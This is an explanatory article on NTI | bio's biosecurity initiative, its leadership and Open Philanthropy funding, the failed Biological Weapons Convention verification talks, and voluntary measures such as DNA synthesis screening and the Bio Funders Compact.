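# NTI | bio and its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative: strategy, leadership and funding

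## Who has led NTI | bio and who has paid for it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit in Washington, DC, that works to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Sam Nunn, a former United States senator, and Ted Turner, a media owner and philanthropist, founded it in 2001. Its biological division, formally titled Global Biological Policy and Programs, is usually called NTI | bio. In October 2018 the division launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI), which tries to prevent advances in biotechnology from leading to accidental or deliberate catastrophe.

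BIRRI deals mainly with the people who carry out, sell and pay for biological research. Jake Jordan, who ran it at the start, told NTI in an early interview that the risks had outpaced governments' ability to oversee them. Jordan thought scientists and professional societies could act sooner if they worked out solutions without waiting for a government mandate, and that governments could then use them.

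A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilisation worldwide. Most outbreaks and laboratory accidents fall far short of this, and the distinction matters here because the programme's largest known donor cares most about the extreme cases. Biosafety means preventing accidental releases of pathogens, and biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse of biological knowledge, materials and facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no verification system. DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier ships the DNA.

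### From 2001 to the launch of BIRRI

NTI has worked on biological threats since it was founded. Margaret Hamburg, a physician and former New York City health commissioner, became its founding vice president for biological programmes in 2001. In an anniversary interview, Hamburg told NTI that Nunn had worried about the Soviet Union's old weapons programmes and about terrorists getting hold of biological agents. Hamburg and Nunn's circle also wanted to cover natural epidemics, reasoning that much the same systems detect and contain an outbreak whatever its cause. One early project got Middle Eastern countries that had long distrusted one another to track infectious disease together. Another was a revolving fund that let the World Health Organization (WHO) send investigators to an outbreak at once, without first raising the money.

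BIRRI came seventeen years later. NTI launched it on 29 October 2018 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before an audience drawn from genomics, virology, microbiology, security, bioethics, research funding and science publishing. The Wellcome Trust (a British charity that funds medical research), the World Economic Forum and the WHO all took part. The participants agreed to take forward a set of proposals, of which NTI listed five:

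- a universal platform to prevent illicit gene synthesis, an idea that later led to free screening software for DNA suppliers;
- financial incentives for biotechnology investors to improve biosecurity;
- standards by which research funders and their grantees would identify and reduce biological risks;
- insurance incentives for reducing those risks;
- seals of approval for experts and institutions that follow good biosecurity practice.

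Working groups were to refine these in 2019, consider pilot projects and plan for wide adoption. NTI thanked one funder for the effort, the Open Philanthropy Project, later called Open Philanthropy and, since November 2025, Coefficient Giving. The Wellcome Trust joined the discussion, but NTI did not name it as a donor.

More than one person is credited with starting BIRRI. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing*, issued when they were NTI's chief executive and president, lists it among the achievements of Elizabeth Cameron, who then headed NTI | bio. When Jordan returned to NTI in 2026, the organisation wrote that he had "launched and led" the initiative. In an August 2026 interview with NTI, Jordan described his role slightly more modestly, saying he "helped to start and lead" it. These accounts are broadly consistent, since Jordan ran the project within the division Cameron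 headed. Jaime Yassif, who is often associated with NTI | bio's later work, arrived the year after the launch.

### The leaders

Cameron joined NTI as senior director in March 2017 and became vice president within a year. She came from the White House, where she had been senior director for global health security and biodefense on the National Security Council staff. NTI credited her with a large part in developing and launching the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' defences against epidemics, in a hiring announcement copied on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. In early 2021 the incoming Biden administration asked Cameron to return and rebuild the same White House office. Hamburg, who had sat on NTI's board since 2017, became interim vice president that February.

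Yassif took a longer route to leading the programme. She has a doctorate in biophysics from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's degree in science and security from King's College London. At the US Department of Defense, she advised on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which works to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction abroad. During the same period, she worked at the health department on the Global Health Security Agenda and on the groundwork for the WHO's external reviews of countries' readiness for outbreaks. Earlier in her career, she also spent time at Chatham House, the Federation of American Scientists, Tsinghua University and NTI itself.

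Yassif was then Open Philanthropy's first programme officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. According to her NTI staff profile, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants there. The money supported new biosecurity programmes at think tanks, training for future leaders of the field, and new work in China and India. It also supported Clade X, an exercise in which players talked through a simulated pandemic, and the beginnings of a debate about global catastrophic biological risks. NTI says these grants "rebuilt the field". This is an employer's praise for its own executive, though NTI supports it with a list of specific work.

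Yassif joined NTI | bio in 2019 as a senior fellow and still had that title in a biography submitted to Congress on 8 December 2021, *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021). NTI promoted her to senior director and lead scientist in early 2022, and later to vice president. NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* gives the senior directorship as her previous post. The exact date of her promotion to vice president is uncertain, but she stepped down at the end of 2025, so she must have led the division for less than four years.

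NTI also announced that its chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and its president, Joan Rohlfing, would leave their posts in 2025. Christine Wormuth now holds both titles. Yassif stayed on for a time as a consultant. NTI still listed her as a senior adviser in March 2026, on a page that Longterm Wiki copied that month. NTI now lists her among former staff, with the affiliation Technology Governance Solutions, LLC.

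Jordan, the current vice president, is a chemical engineer who said in that early interview that he never took a biology class in college. He spent almost a decade supporting DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, before joining NTI in 2018. He left in 2020 to oversee contracts supporting DARPA and went on to manage a $400 million portfolio of scientific and engineering contracts. In those years he also assisted Operation Warp Speed, the US government's COVID-19 vaccine programme, and advised on the creation of ARPA-H, a health agency modelled on DARPA. He returned to NTI in March 2026. Jordan told NTI that the division brings together the people who build biotechnology and the people who govern it, tests promising ideas and writes guides that others can use, but does not run a lab or serve as a regulator.

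When NTI appointed Yassif vice president, it defined the post as overseeing work to reduce GCBRs, strengthen biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and hold countries to account for progress on health security. According to the September 2025 job advertisement, NTI's *Vice President* (2025), the vice president reports to the chief executive, supervises a team of nine, speaks for NTI in public and sets the direction of every project in the division. The role also includes leading the programme's fundraising, both looking after existing donors and finding new ones.

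### The grant of October 2017

Open Philanthropy was the main existing donor for most of this period. It made its first large grant to the programme, $6 million over three years, in October 2017, a year before BIRRI. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* explains the reasoning in unusual detail for a philanthropic gift.

Open Philanthropy had three main reasons for making the grant. NTI had a record of results in nuclear security and arms control, and seemed especially good at making progress with foreign governments on awkward security questions. Cameron had the experience to expand NTI's biological work. NTI also appeared open to work on preventing global catastrophes, although Open Philanthropy did not expect it to share "our degree of focus" on them and forecast only moderate engagement with the idea during the grant. Underlying these reasons was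 Open Philanthropy's view that biosecurity was neglected, especially the worst-case risks.

The budget gave about $2.1 million to staff time, $2.65 million to direct project costs, $750,000 to ideas that might come up along the way and $500,000 to overhead. NTI planned biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research (research that could be used for harm as well as good) and a project on new ways to watch for outbreaks. In a January 2018 release, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving $6M Grant to NTI*, NTI added that the money would help to "catalyze international biosecurity norms and innovation", which comes close to describing BIRRI, though the initiative did not yet have a name.

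Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that NTI had ambitious plans and too few people to carry them out, so hiring or projects might run late. It also expected that other funders would give the programme little general support during the grant, though some would probably pay for particular projects. In effect, it expected to be the only substantial source of general support, which is more useful to a small organisation than project funding because it pays the salaries of people who can decide what to work on next.

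### The grants as a whole

Seven other grants from Open Philanthropy went to NTI's biological work between 2017 and 2023.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Planning the Global Health Security Index |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 over three years | General and project support for the biosecurity programme |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 over two years | Creating the Index |
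| November 2018 | $1,904,942 over three years | Projects on GCBRs, including the BWC, state biological threats and international dialogues |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 over three years, as later amended | The biosecurity programme: GCBRs, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work |
| December 2021 | $1,250,000 over two years | Reducing GCBRs, including advocacy to governments |
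| 2023 | $7,831,500 over three years | Reducing GCBRs, including gene synthesis safeguards, the regime against biological weapons and building the field |

The eight grants total about $29.5 million. Two of them paid for the Global Health Security Index, a country-by-country assessment of the capacity to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, which NTI built with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Open Philanthropy first made a small grant, *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Planning Grant for Global Health Security Index* (2017), and then paid for an index of at least 194 countries. Without those two grants, the total is about $25.5 million.

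The amount of the February 2020 grant in the table is uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists the grant at $8 million and says it changed the amount in August 2020 and again in January 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has paid for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. It mentions the same two changes but lists the grant at $7,000,045. The reason for the difference is unclear. With the lower figure, the total without the Index is about $24.5 million.

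How much of this money reached BIRRI is unknown. The grants supported the division as a whole, and neither NTI nor Open Philanthropy has given a figure for the initiative. Open Philanthropy had made three of the eight grants by 29 October 2018, and two of those were for the Index, so the October 2017 grant very probably paid for BIRRI's launch. Open Philanthropy listed safeguards for gene synthesis first among the aims of the 2023 grant. BIRRI had worked on gene synthesis since the Cambridge meeting, but there is no separate amount for that work either.

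Other donors are easier to find for the Index than for BIRRI. In 2017, NTI announced that the Robertson Foundation, set up by the investor Julian Robertson and his family, had added a grant to Open Philanthropy's funding for planning. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave the Index $250,000, according to NTI; Open Philanthropy's July 2018 grant was fourteen times as large. No second funder is known for BIRRI, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a launch announcement need not list later funders.

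### Yassif on both sides of the grants

Yassif worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded NTI, before she joined NTI. She was the investigator, Open Philanthropy's term for the staff member who examines a proposed grant, for both the October 2017 grant and the July 2018 grant for the Index. For the 2017 grant, she met Cameron and Deborah Rosenblum, NTI's executive vice president, several times and commented on the draft budget and project notes. The two grants were worth about $9.6 million together, nearly a quarter of the $40 million that NTI says she handled at Open Philanthropy.

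Open Philanthropy lists a different investigator, Claire Zabel, for the November 2018 grant, which brought Yassif to NTI. NTI announced the grant and the hire together, saying Yassif would join as a senior fellow to carry out the new projects. These aimed to strengthen the BWC, reduce biological threats from "powerful actors" and promote international dialogue on catastrophic risks. Both organisations disclosed their roles at the time.

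### Does one large funder narrow the agenda?

A donor that supplies most of the general support in a small field can shape its questions without giving orders, even if no one behaves badly. Organisations hire for the projects the donor likes, young researchers train on those projects, and the people best placed to object may need the same donor's money next year. Some of the evidence fits this concern. NTI's openness to work on global catastrophes was one of the stated reasons for the first large grant, and reducing GCBRs appears in the stated purpose of every later grant except those for the Index and COVID-19. Yassif's portfolio at Open Philanthropy also paid for think-tank programmes, leadership training and the debate about GCBRs itself, so the grants helped spread the idea that justified them. If the agenda did narrow, it probably drew attention away from ordinary epidemics and weak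 health systems, which kill people every year without threatening civilisation.

Open Philanthropy says it chose biosecurity because it thought others neglected the field. It expected NTI to get little general support from anyone else, so without one large funder the programme might realistically have been much smaller. It also did not expect NTI to adopt all of its priorities. About $4.5 million of the $29.5 million went to the Index and to COVID-19, and Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)* lists help for local decision-makers and for low-income countries among the possible uses of the COVID-19 money. NTI has continued this kind of work. In August 2026 Jordan pointed to its newly released Africa Health Security Index and called natural outbreaks a serious concern, much as Hamburg had in 2001.

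Neglect explains why NTI relied on one donor, but it doesn't lessen the donor's influence, because an organisation with no other source of general support is the least able to refuse a condition. The second half of this reply, that the broader health work survived, is better evidence. A funder interested only in the extreme cases would have had little reason to want that work, but its survival cannot show which projects NTI never proposed.

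How much the division depends on these grants is partly guesswork, because its total income is not on record alongside them. The 2023 grant averages about $2.6 million a year over three years, which would cover much of the cost of a team of nine. It ends in 2026. Coefficient Giving invited new biosecurity proposals that spring, but there is no sign so far of a further grant to NTI.

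## Why NTI | bio does not rely on treaties alone

Yassif explained the strategy behind these grants at length in a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. NTI divides its work on global catastrophic biological risks into "shaping intent" and "constraining capabilities".

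Shaping intent means convincing governments that biological weapons aren't worth having. This is necessary because a determined state can buy the equipment and hire the scientists, and outsiders can at best slow it down. Constraining capabilities means making it harder for terrorists to build a weapon and less likely that a careless laboratory will accidentally release an engineered pathogen. Terrorists and laboratories both depend on other people for money, materials and knowledge, and those suppliers can ask questions or refuse. BIRRI works on constraining capabilities.

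### Why a state might want a biological weapon

Yassif saw three ways a state could end up with a bioweapons programme. Its government may fear that a rival already has one, or it may expect a military advantage and think it can escape blame. Scientists and agencies inside a large bureaucracy may also push for work that the country's leaders never wanted. When Wiblin asked how a biological weapon would help a country defend itself against someone else's, Yassif answered that a state unable to afford strong conventional forces might see it as a cheap way to offset a stronger enemy.

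Yassif proposed transparency to calm rivals' fears, better investigation of suspicious outbreaks so that those responsible are less likely to go undetected, and accountability for those found responsible. Accountability is by far the least developed of the three. Yassif mentioned financial penalties, diplomatic isolation and military responses, but told Wiblin that nobody was pursuing a policy agenda on accountability. She also doubted that punishment is appropriate for an honest accident. Wiblin pointed out that deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the consequences. NTI's proposals mostly raise the chance of detection and leave the consequences to political decisions.

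### What the treaty lacks

Yassif thought the BWC, the obvious forum for this work, was badly equipped for it. In 2021 its Implementation Support Unit had three staff and an annual budget of $1.5 million, about the cost of running one McDonald's restaurant. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. They exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, known as confidence-building measures. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, found that few states take part, that the declarations may be incomplete and that hardly anyone analyses them.

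Governments spent ten years trying to add something stronger. In 1991 they set up VEREX, a group of experts, to study whether verification was technically feasible. It identified 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites (Stiefel, Essix and colleagues, *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, 2025). In 1994 the member states set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text in March 2001. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

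### Could the talks have succeeded?

Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, thought the talks on a BWC protocol were doomed from the start. In *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), he blames the 1994 mandate, which won consensus only by including everyone's aims. Western countries wanted measures to check compliance. Russia wanted definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that Ward groups with China, wanted trade and scientific aid.

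The treaty bans agents held without a peaceful justification, so a violation depends on what a state intends. Russia proposed threshold quantities, below which a facility would have counted as compliant. Ward feared this would create legal "safe harbors" for weapons work, and suspected Russia of protecting a programme of its own. Russia also wanted the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise any investigation of a suspected violator.

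Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against export controls. They wanted to abolish the Australia Group, through which mostly Western countries coordinate limits on sensitive exports, and to let a panel overrule a country that refused a sale. Ward objected that the country could justify its decision only by revealing secret intelligence. Western governments also could not agree on how intrusive inspections should be. Since every state had a veto, Ward concluded that the talks could produce only a harmful protocol or no protocol, whatever the United States did.

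Yassif found much of this compelling and told Wiblin that putting all the blame on the United States was "facile". But she warned that Ward was a participant with an American point of view, and said she did not agree with all of it.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, writing shortly before the rejection, believed that agreement was close. In *Allergic Reaction*, she argues that American critics faulted the protocol for not catching every cheat, which it was never meant to do. She reasons that if a government had to declare its large commercial plants and accept visits to them, it could no longer safely hide a weapons programme there and would have to move the work to secret sites, where it was more likely to be exposed. She adds that the United States had itself demanded several of the weaknesses it complained about, including a ban on taking samples during routine visits. Pearson, Dando and Sims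 (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, report that in the two days before Mahley spoke, delegates representing more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision.

Backing the text as a basis did not mean accepting it. Jez Littlewood, who worked for the secretariat of the talks, found that 28 states had asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory. In *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, a review of Littlewood's history, Tucker reports that Littlewood considered the protocol "not a done deal" but still saw the United States as the principal cause of the failure. Tucker thinks the opponents could not have blocked the protocol outright if Washington had supported it. Some members wanted to adopt it without the United States, according to NTI, but Tóth saw no sense in leaving out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

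Ward shows that agreement was a long way off in 2001, but probably not that it was impossible. He concedes that similar compromise texts had rescued the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear testing, and the American withdrawal came before anyone could find out whether one would work again. For NTI, it may not matter much whether Ward or Rosenberg is right. Either a few hostile governments can stop the treaty from improving, as Ward's account implies, or a change of administration in one country can, as Rosenberg's does. In both cases, an organisation that wanted results within a few years had good reason to work outside the treaty as well.

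### The case for a stronger treaty now

The best argument for returning to the treaty is that nothing else reaches states in the same way. A company that checks DNA orders has no control over a government laboratory that makes its own DNA. As Rosenberg pointed out, a stronger treaty doesn't have to detect every violation to be useful if it makes cheating harder to hide. Investigators also have better tools than VEREX could consider, including modern genetic analysis and software that searches large amounts of public data.

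On 7 December 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres told a BWC working group that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

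The member states created the working group at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022. It covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific advances, national laws and the treaty's own institutions. Its ninth session, in August 2026, made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, and delegates agreed on wording for the make-up of one of its committees, according to CBW Events (2026), which publishes daily reports from the meetings. States still disagreed over transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse it, much the same dispute that Ward described. That left the group five negotiating days to finish its report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Its last session was in December, and the Tenth Review Conference follows in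 2027.

### NTI's own work on the treaty

NTI has stayed involved in this debate. In an August 2025 paper, Stiefel and colleagues, including Yassif, sought an approach more ambitious than today's declarations and more practical than full verification, which they called "enhanced transparency". They did not insist on full verification, because biotechnology is used throughout the civilian economy and almost all of it has both peaceful and hostile uses.

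The paper distinguishes a state's capacity (its buildings, equipment and money), its capability (what its people know how to do) and its intent. Capacity is the easiest to observe but proves the least. Fort Detrick, once the centre of the American weapons programme, has far more capacity today than it had then, yet the paper describes its present work as peaceful. Intent matters most and is the hardest to establish, so the paper calls for several kinds of evidence that might reveal a pattern over time.

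They made six recommendations:

- define the threats that transparency measures should address;
- test whether public data, analysed with AI, can reveal suspicious activity;
- run trial site visits that include taking samples, with protection for trade secrets;
- modernise the yearly declarations;
- create a standard process by which states can demonstrate and assess compliance;
- strengthen the support unit as a step towards a full treaty organisation.

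They also hoped that governments would repeat the technical study of the 1990s as a "VEREX 2.0". Only governments can adopt most of this list, but a research group could start on the public data without waiting for them. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends the treaty's reliance on intent. It recommends keeping the broad definition of a biological weapon, because it can cover technologies that nobody has invented yet, and finding better ways to apply it.

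The Joint Assessment Mechanism addresses the narrower problem of outbreaks that might be natural, accidental or deliberate. These fall at what NTI (2021) called the "seam" between existing mechanisms. The WHO is good at investigating natural outbreaks but has little experience with laboratory accidents. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged biological attack, although by 2021 no one had used that power for a biological case, and a government that suspects a laboratory accident has no attack to allege. Yassif thought the argument over the origins of COVID-19 had made this gap clear, though NTI began working on it before the pandemic.

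NTI proposed to put the new mechanism under the secretary-general. The mechanism would draw on a network of laboratories and keep a list of trained and tested experts, chosen before any crisis to give governments less chance to fight over the names. It is hard to decide what should trigger an investigation, because the mechanism may never operate if the threshold is too high, and governments will use it to harass one another if the threshold is too low. In 2021 Yassif had no settled answer. NTI has since run working groups and published a fuller design, but the mechanism is still a proposal. It would also need governments to cooperate, including, in the worst case, the one under suspicion.

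### Where someone can intervene in research

Wiblin was initially pessimistic about constraining capabilities because biotechnology spreads quickly, so slowing access might gain very little time. Yassif replied that governments are slow, but the scientists, companies, funders and publishers who drive the technology are not, and that safeguards can keep up if these people build them into their ordinary work. She wanted to act at every stage of a project, starting as early as possible.

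Funders come first because they can stop or change an experiment before anyone carries it out. Yassif found that only some government agencies and charities review proposals for possible misuse. Investors in start-ups told NTI it was too early to worry about misuse, and other investors would not ask for more than the law requires, for fear of putting their companies at a disadvantage. NTI responded with a joint pledge by funders, so that none would have to act alone.

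University committees that oversee research usually know how to prevent accidental releases, but few review the risk of deliberate misuse, partly because nobody has defined what such a review should involve. NTI hoped to add this task to the work of these existing committees. National rules offered little support. The Global Health Security Index had found evidence of effective oversight of dual-use research in fewer than 5% of countries.

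Suppliers control the materials, and many companies that make DNA to order already screened their orders without any legal duty to do so, since a link to an attack would ruin them. The best estimate Yassif had heard was that these firms held about 80% of the market. Wiblin objected that a malicious buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen. She answered that a firm known for serving such buyers would not last, and that intelligence agencies have far less to watch if only a small part of the market doesn't screen. Her answer applies better to a notorious firm than to an obscure one with mostly honest customers. Screening orders also does little for general equipment such as centrifuges, because the seller can only check the customer.

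Publishers come at the end of the research process. Leading journals had agreed years earlier to look for dangerous material, but Yassif still saw papers that she thought should not have been published in the form they were. Editors told her, reasonably, that they could not be solely responsible for catching such material so late. Preprint servers make screening harder because authors can post a paper within a day.

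Yassif thought the main obstacle at each stage was usually a lack of tools and expertise, and only sometimes a lack of will. NTI therefore treats these bodies as allies that need help. She admitted, however, that scientists advance by producing striking results and are seldom rewarded for caution. Some researchers also think biosecurity specialists exaggerate the danger, and she conceded that no one knows how large it is.

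Benchtop DNA synthesis shows what she meant by acting early. When a laboratory orders DNA from a company, the company can check the order before shipping the DNA. A benchtop machine prints DNA in the laboratory itself, so that check is lost unless the manufacturer builds one into the machine. This is fairly easy to do before the machines are common. Later, someone has to find all the machines without safeguards and persuade their owners to change them. In 2021 NTI was already discussing built-in safeguards with developers, and it later published a report urging governments, industry and scientists to oversee the devices.

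### The arithmetic of layered defence

None of these measures is close to complete. Yassif's answer was layered defence, in which many partial barriers each remove some of the risk. Wiblin suggested five or ten measures that might each cut the risk by 50%, or perhaps 30%, and Yassif said this was basically right. Nobody had measured those percentages, but they show why the idea is attractive.

If each layer independently removes a fraction *r* of the risk that reaches it, *n* layers leave (1 − *r*)ⁿ of the original risk. Five layers that each halve the risk leave 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five that each cut it by 30% leave 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and it takes ten of them to reach about 3%.

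The simple calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of the risk comes from people who can get past every layer, perhaps because they hold respectable posts and everyone trusts them, and that each layer stops 62.5% of the risk from everyone else. Tested alone, each layer still halves the total risk. All five together leave about 21%, about seven times as much as the simple calculation gives, because the same people get through each time. A sixth layer of the same kind would hardly help, but one that did not depend on trust in the customer might help a great deal.

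An attacker may also avoid some of the layers, such as funders and journals, by paying for their own work and never publishing it. Funders and journals can still keep dangerous methods out of the literature that the attacker reads, but they can't block the attacker directly, as a DNA supplier can.

### One best intervention, or many?

Yassif told Wiblin that she had "spirited debates" with effective altruists, though she praised their money and rigour. In her experience, they tended to look for one intervention 100 or 1,000 times better than the rest, and to prefer technology because it let them avoid building coalitions. Some also thought states were so much more dangerous than terrorists that they could set terrorists aside.

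They have a good case. Money and skilled people are scarce, as Yassif said of her own team. If one of five projects is 100 times as effective as each of the others, splitting the budget evenly achieves only about a fifth of what funding the best one alone would. The arithmetic of layers also supports them. If each of five layers halves the remaining risk, the first removes 50 percentage points and the fifth about three. Technology can also avoid the vetoes that ruined the protocol. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official for whom Yassif once worked, wanted DNA sequencing everywhere to spot new pathogens, followed by very fast production of vaccines. That would help against a state, a terrorist or a natural outbreak, without anyone having to work out a government's intentions.

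Yassif supported Weber's plan and wanted a great deal of money for it, but she objected to relying on it alone, because any system can fail and there would be no backup. She also doubted that anyone can identify the best intervention in advance. The calculation about the split budget assumes that the funder already knows which project is 100 times better, and a funder who spends everything on the wrong one may get very little. Sequencing and vaccines also need institutions to share the data and deliver the doses.

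Yassif's rule for setting priorities was to find the biggest gaps and fill those first. When Wiblin pressed her to choose, she named DNA synthesis screening, then funders and publishers. Both sides rank their options but disagree about how much to trust the ranking. With so little evidence on how well any of these measures works, a short list seems wiser than relying on one measure, though Yassif gives no clear rule for when the list has grown too long.

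### The three-legged stool

At the 2025 BIRRI meeting in Amsterdam, NTI presented a newer formula for governing biotechnology, a "three-legged stool". NTI (2025) described its three parts as technical solutions that protect new tools from misuse, global platforms for developing and sharing good practice, and incentives for wide adoption, including national guidelines, regulations and money.

Most of this was already present in 2021, when Yassif wanted a new international organisation to promote norms, develop tools and reward people for using them. She also favoured regulation where it made sense. In the stool model, adoption is a separate task, as important as inventing the tool. Free screening software changes little if a company has no reason to install it, and the model now explicitly includes government rules as one possible reason. It keeps BIRRI's founding idea that scientists can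 act first, but adds a definite role for governments afterwards.

It can do much less to shape intent, since a tax benefit for careful DNA suppliers will not change the plans of a government that wants a weapon. When Jordan spoke to NTI in August 2026, he described practical guardrails against misuse by non-state actors but said that risks from states "need additional tools". He pointed to the 2027 Review Conference as a chance to strengthen the treaty.

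## What the initiative has produced, and whether voluntary measures are enough

The universal platform against illicit gene synthesis has advanced the furthest of the five proposals from the 2018 Cambridge meeting. It became the Common Mechanism, free software that helps DNA companies check their orders. The proposal for funders became a public pledge. NTI has produced much less from the other three, which concerned investors, insurance and seals of approval.

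### The Common Mechanism and IBBIS

When NTI and the World Economic Forum took up the platform in 2019, most countries did not require DNA companies to screen orders. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* explains why even companies willing to screen had reason to do less of it. As DNA became cheaper, reviewing suspicious orders made up a growing share of their costs. The official lists of known pathogens they checked orders against also lagged behind the science, and many countries had no authority to which a company could report a suspicious customer. NTI wanted a shared, regularly updated system so that a new company could screen properly without building its own.

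NTI developed the software with a Technical Consortium of specialists from industry, universities, governments and civil society. According to *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024), the software looks for sequences of concern, finds the regulated pathogens that an order most resembles, and identifies benign genes. It needs to identify benign genes because dangerous and harmless organisms share many ordinary genes, and flagging all of them would overwhelm users with false alarms. Even when a match is real, the company still has to check the customer, since vaccine researchers also need pathogen DNA. NTI planned guidance for these checks as well.

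The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the international organisation that Yassif was planning in 2021, now distributes the software. In June 2022 NTI expected IBBIS to launch within the year, but it launched at least a year late, in 2024, as a Swiss foundation.

In late 2026, IBBIS reported on adoption in an update to *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. IBBIS sorts organisations into six stages, from considering the software to using it. Over one quarter, the total number of organisations grew by 21.43%, the number using the software grew by 25%, and China's share of the total rose from 10.71% to 17.65%. IBBIS gave no absolute numbers. The smallest totals that fit these percentages are 28 organisations at the start of the quarter and 34 at the end, but the real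 totals could be a multiple of these. IBBIS attributed the growth in users partly to a low base, so there may be only a handful of users.

Among the newer contacts, a company in Latin America now screens every order automatically, and a large Chinese provider with customers in more than 100 countries tested the software within six weeks. The median time from first contact to adoption is seven months. Until 2026, IBBIS had nobody working full time on persuading companies to use the software.

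### Funders and investors

In 2022 NTI was testing a public commitment by funders to review the biosecurity of projects before funding them. By the 2023 BIRRI meeting, NTI intended the commitment to help investors too. The separate 2018 proposal on investors probably became part of this commitment, since there is no sign of a financial reward for those who take care.

NTI launched the commitment in June 2024 as the Bio Funders Compact, together with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. According to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*, the first signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. In May 2025 NTI wrote of "a growing coalition of funders" but named only these three as signatories. It is unclear how many have joined since.

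The Compact also has a forum where funders compare methods. At its second meeting, in May 2025, NTI previewed a tool to help them decide whether to fund high-risk work. CEPI and Sentinel Bio exist to reduce pandemic risk, so signing probably changed little for them. It would matter more if the large general funders of biology joined. The Wellcome Trust took part in the 2018 launch of BIRRI but was not among the first three signatories.

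### Insurance and seals of approval

The insurance idea has made little progress. Insurers could reward precautions before anything goes wrong by charging careless laboratories more or refusing to cover them. In October 2026, eight years after the launch, NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* was still calling for insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to examine the question together. It lists some of the difficulties. An infectious release can keep causing harm long after the laboratory has closed, and in countries where the laboratory never operated. Several companies may have contributed to the same experiment.

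By 2023 NTI had narrowed the seals of approval to DNA suppliers, and there is no sign that it ever awarded one. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that a public seal has a drawback, because malicious buyers can use a list of the companies that screen to see which ones to avoid.

### Did the risk fall?

In September 2026 NTI wrote that the Compact, the Common Mechanism and a set of commitments by scientific publishers "close vulnerability gaps". BIRRI made or obtained these, but nobody has shown that they made an attack or an accident less likely. Counting attacks can't show whether they did, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, before BIRRI or since.

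It would help to know whether a funder has changed a dangerous experiment because of the Compact, or whether suppliers now refuse more of the orders they should. A 2025 test suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Specialists dispute its method, but IFP reports that later unpublished studies support the general finding. Repeating such a test every year could show a trend.

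### When four-fifths of the market screens

Companies began screening voluntarily long before any government required it, because they could act quickly and had reputations to lose. Cheap tools then led more companies to screen, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. It also reports that many in the industry now want the law to require screening. They have a commercial reason. A company that skips the checks saves money and ships sooner, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains, and customers can't easily verify a competitor's claim to screen.

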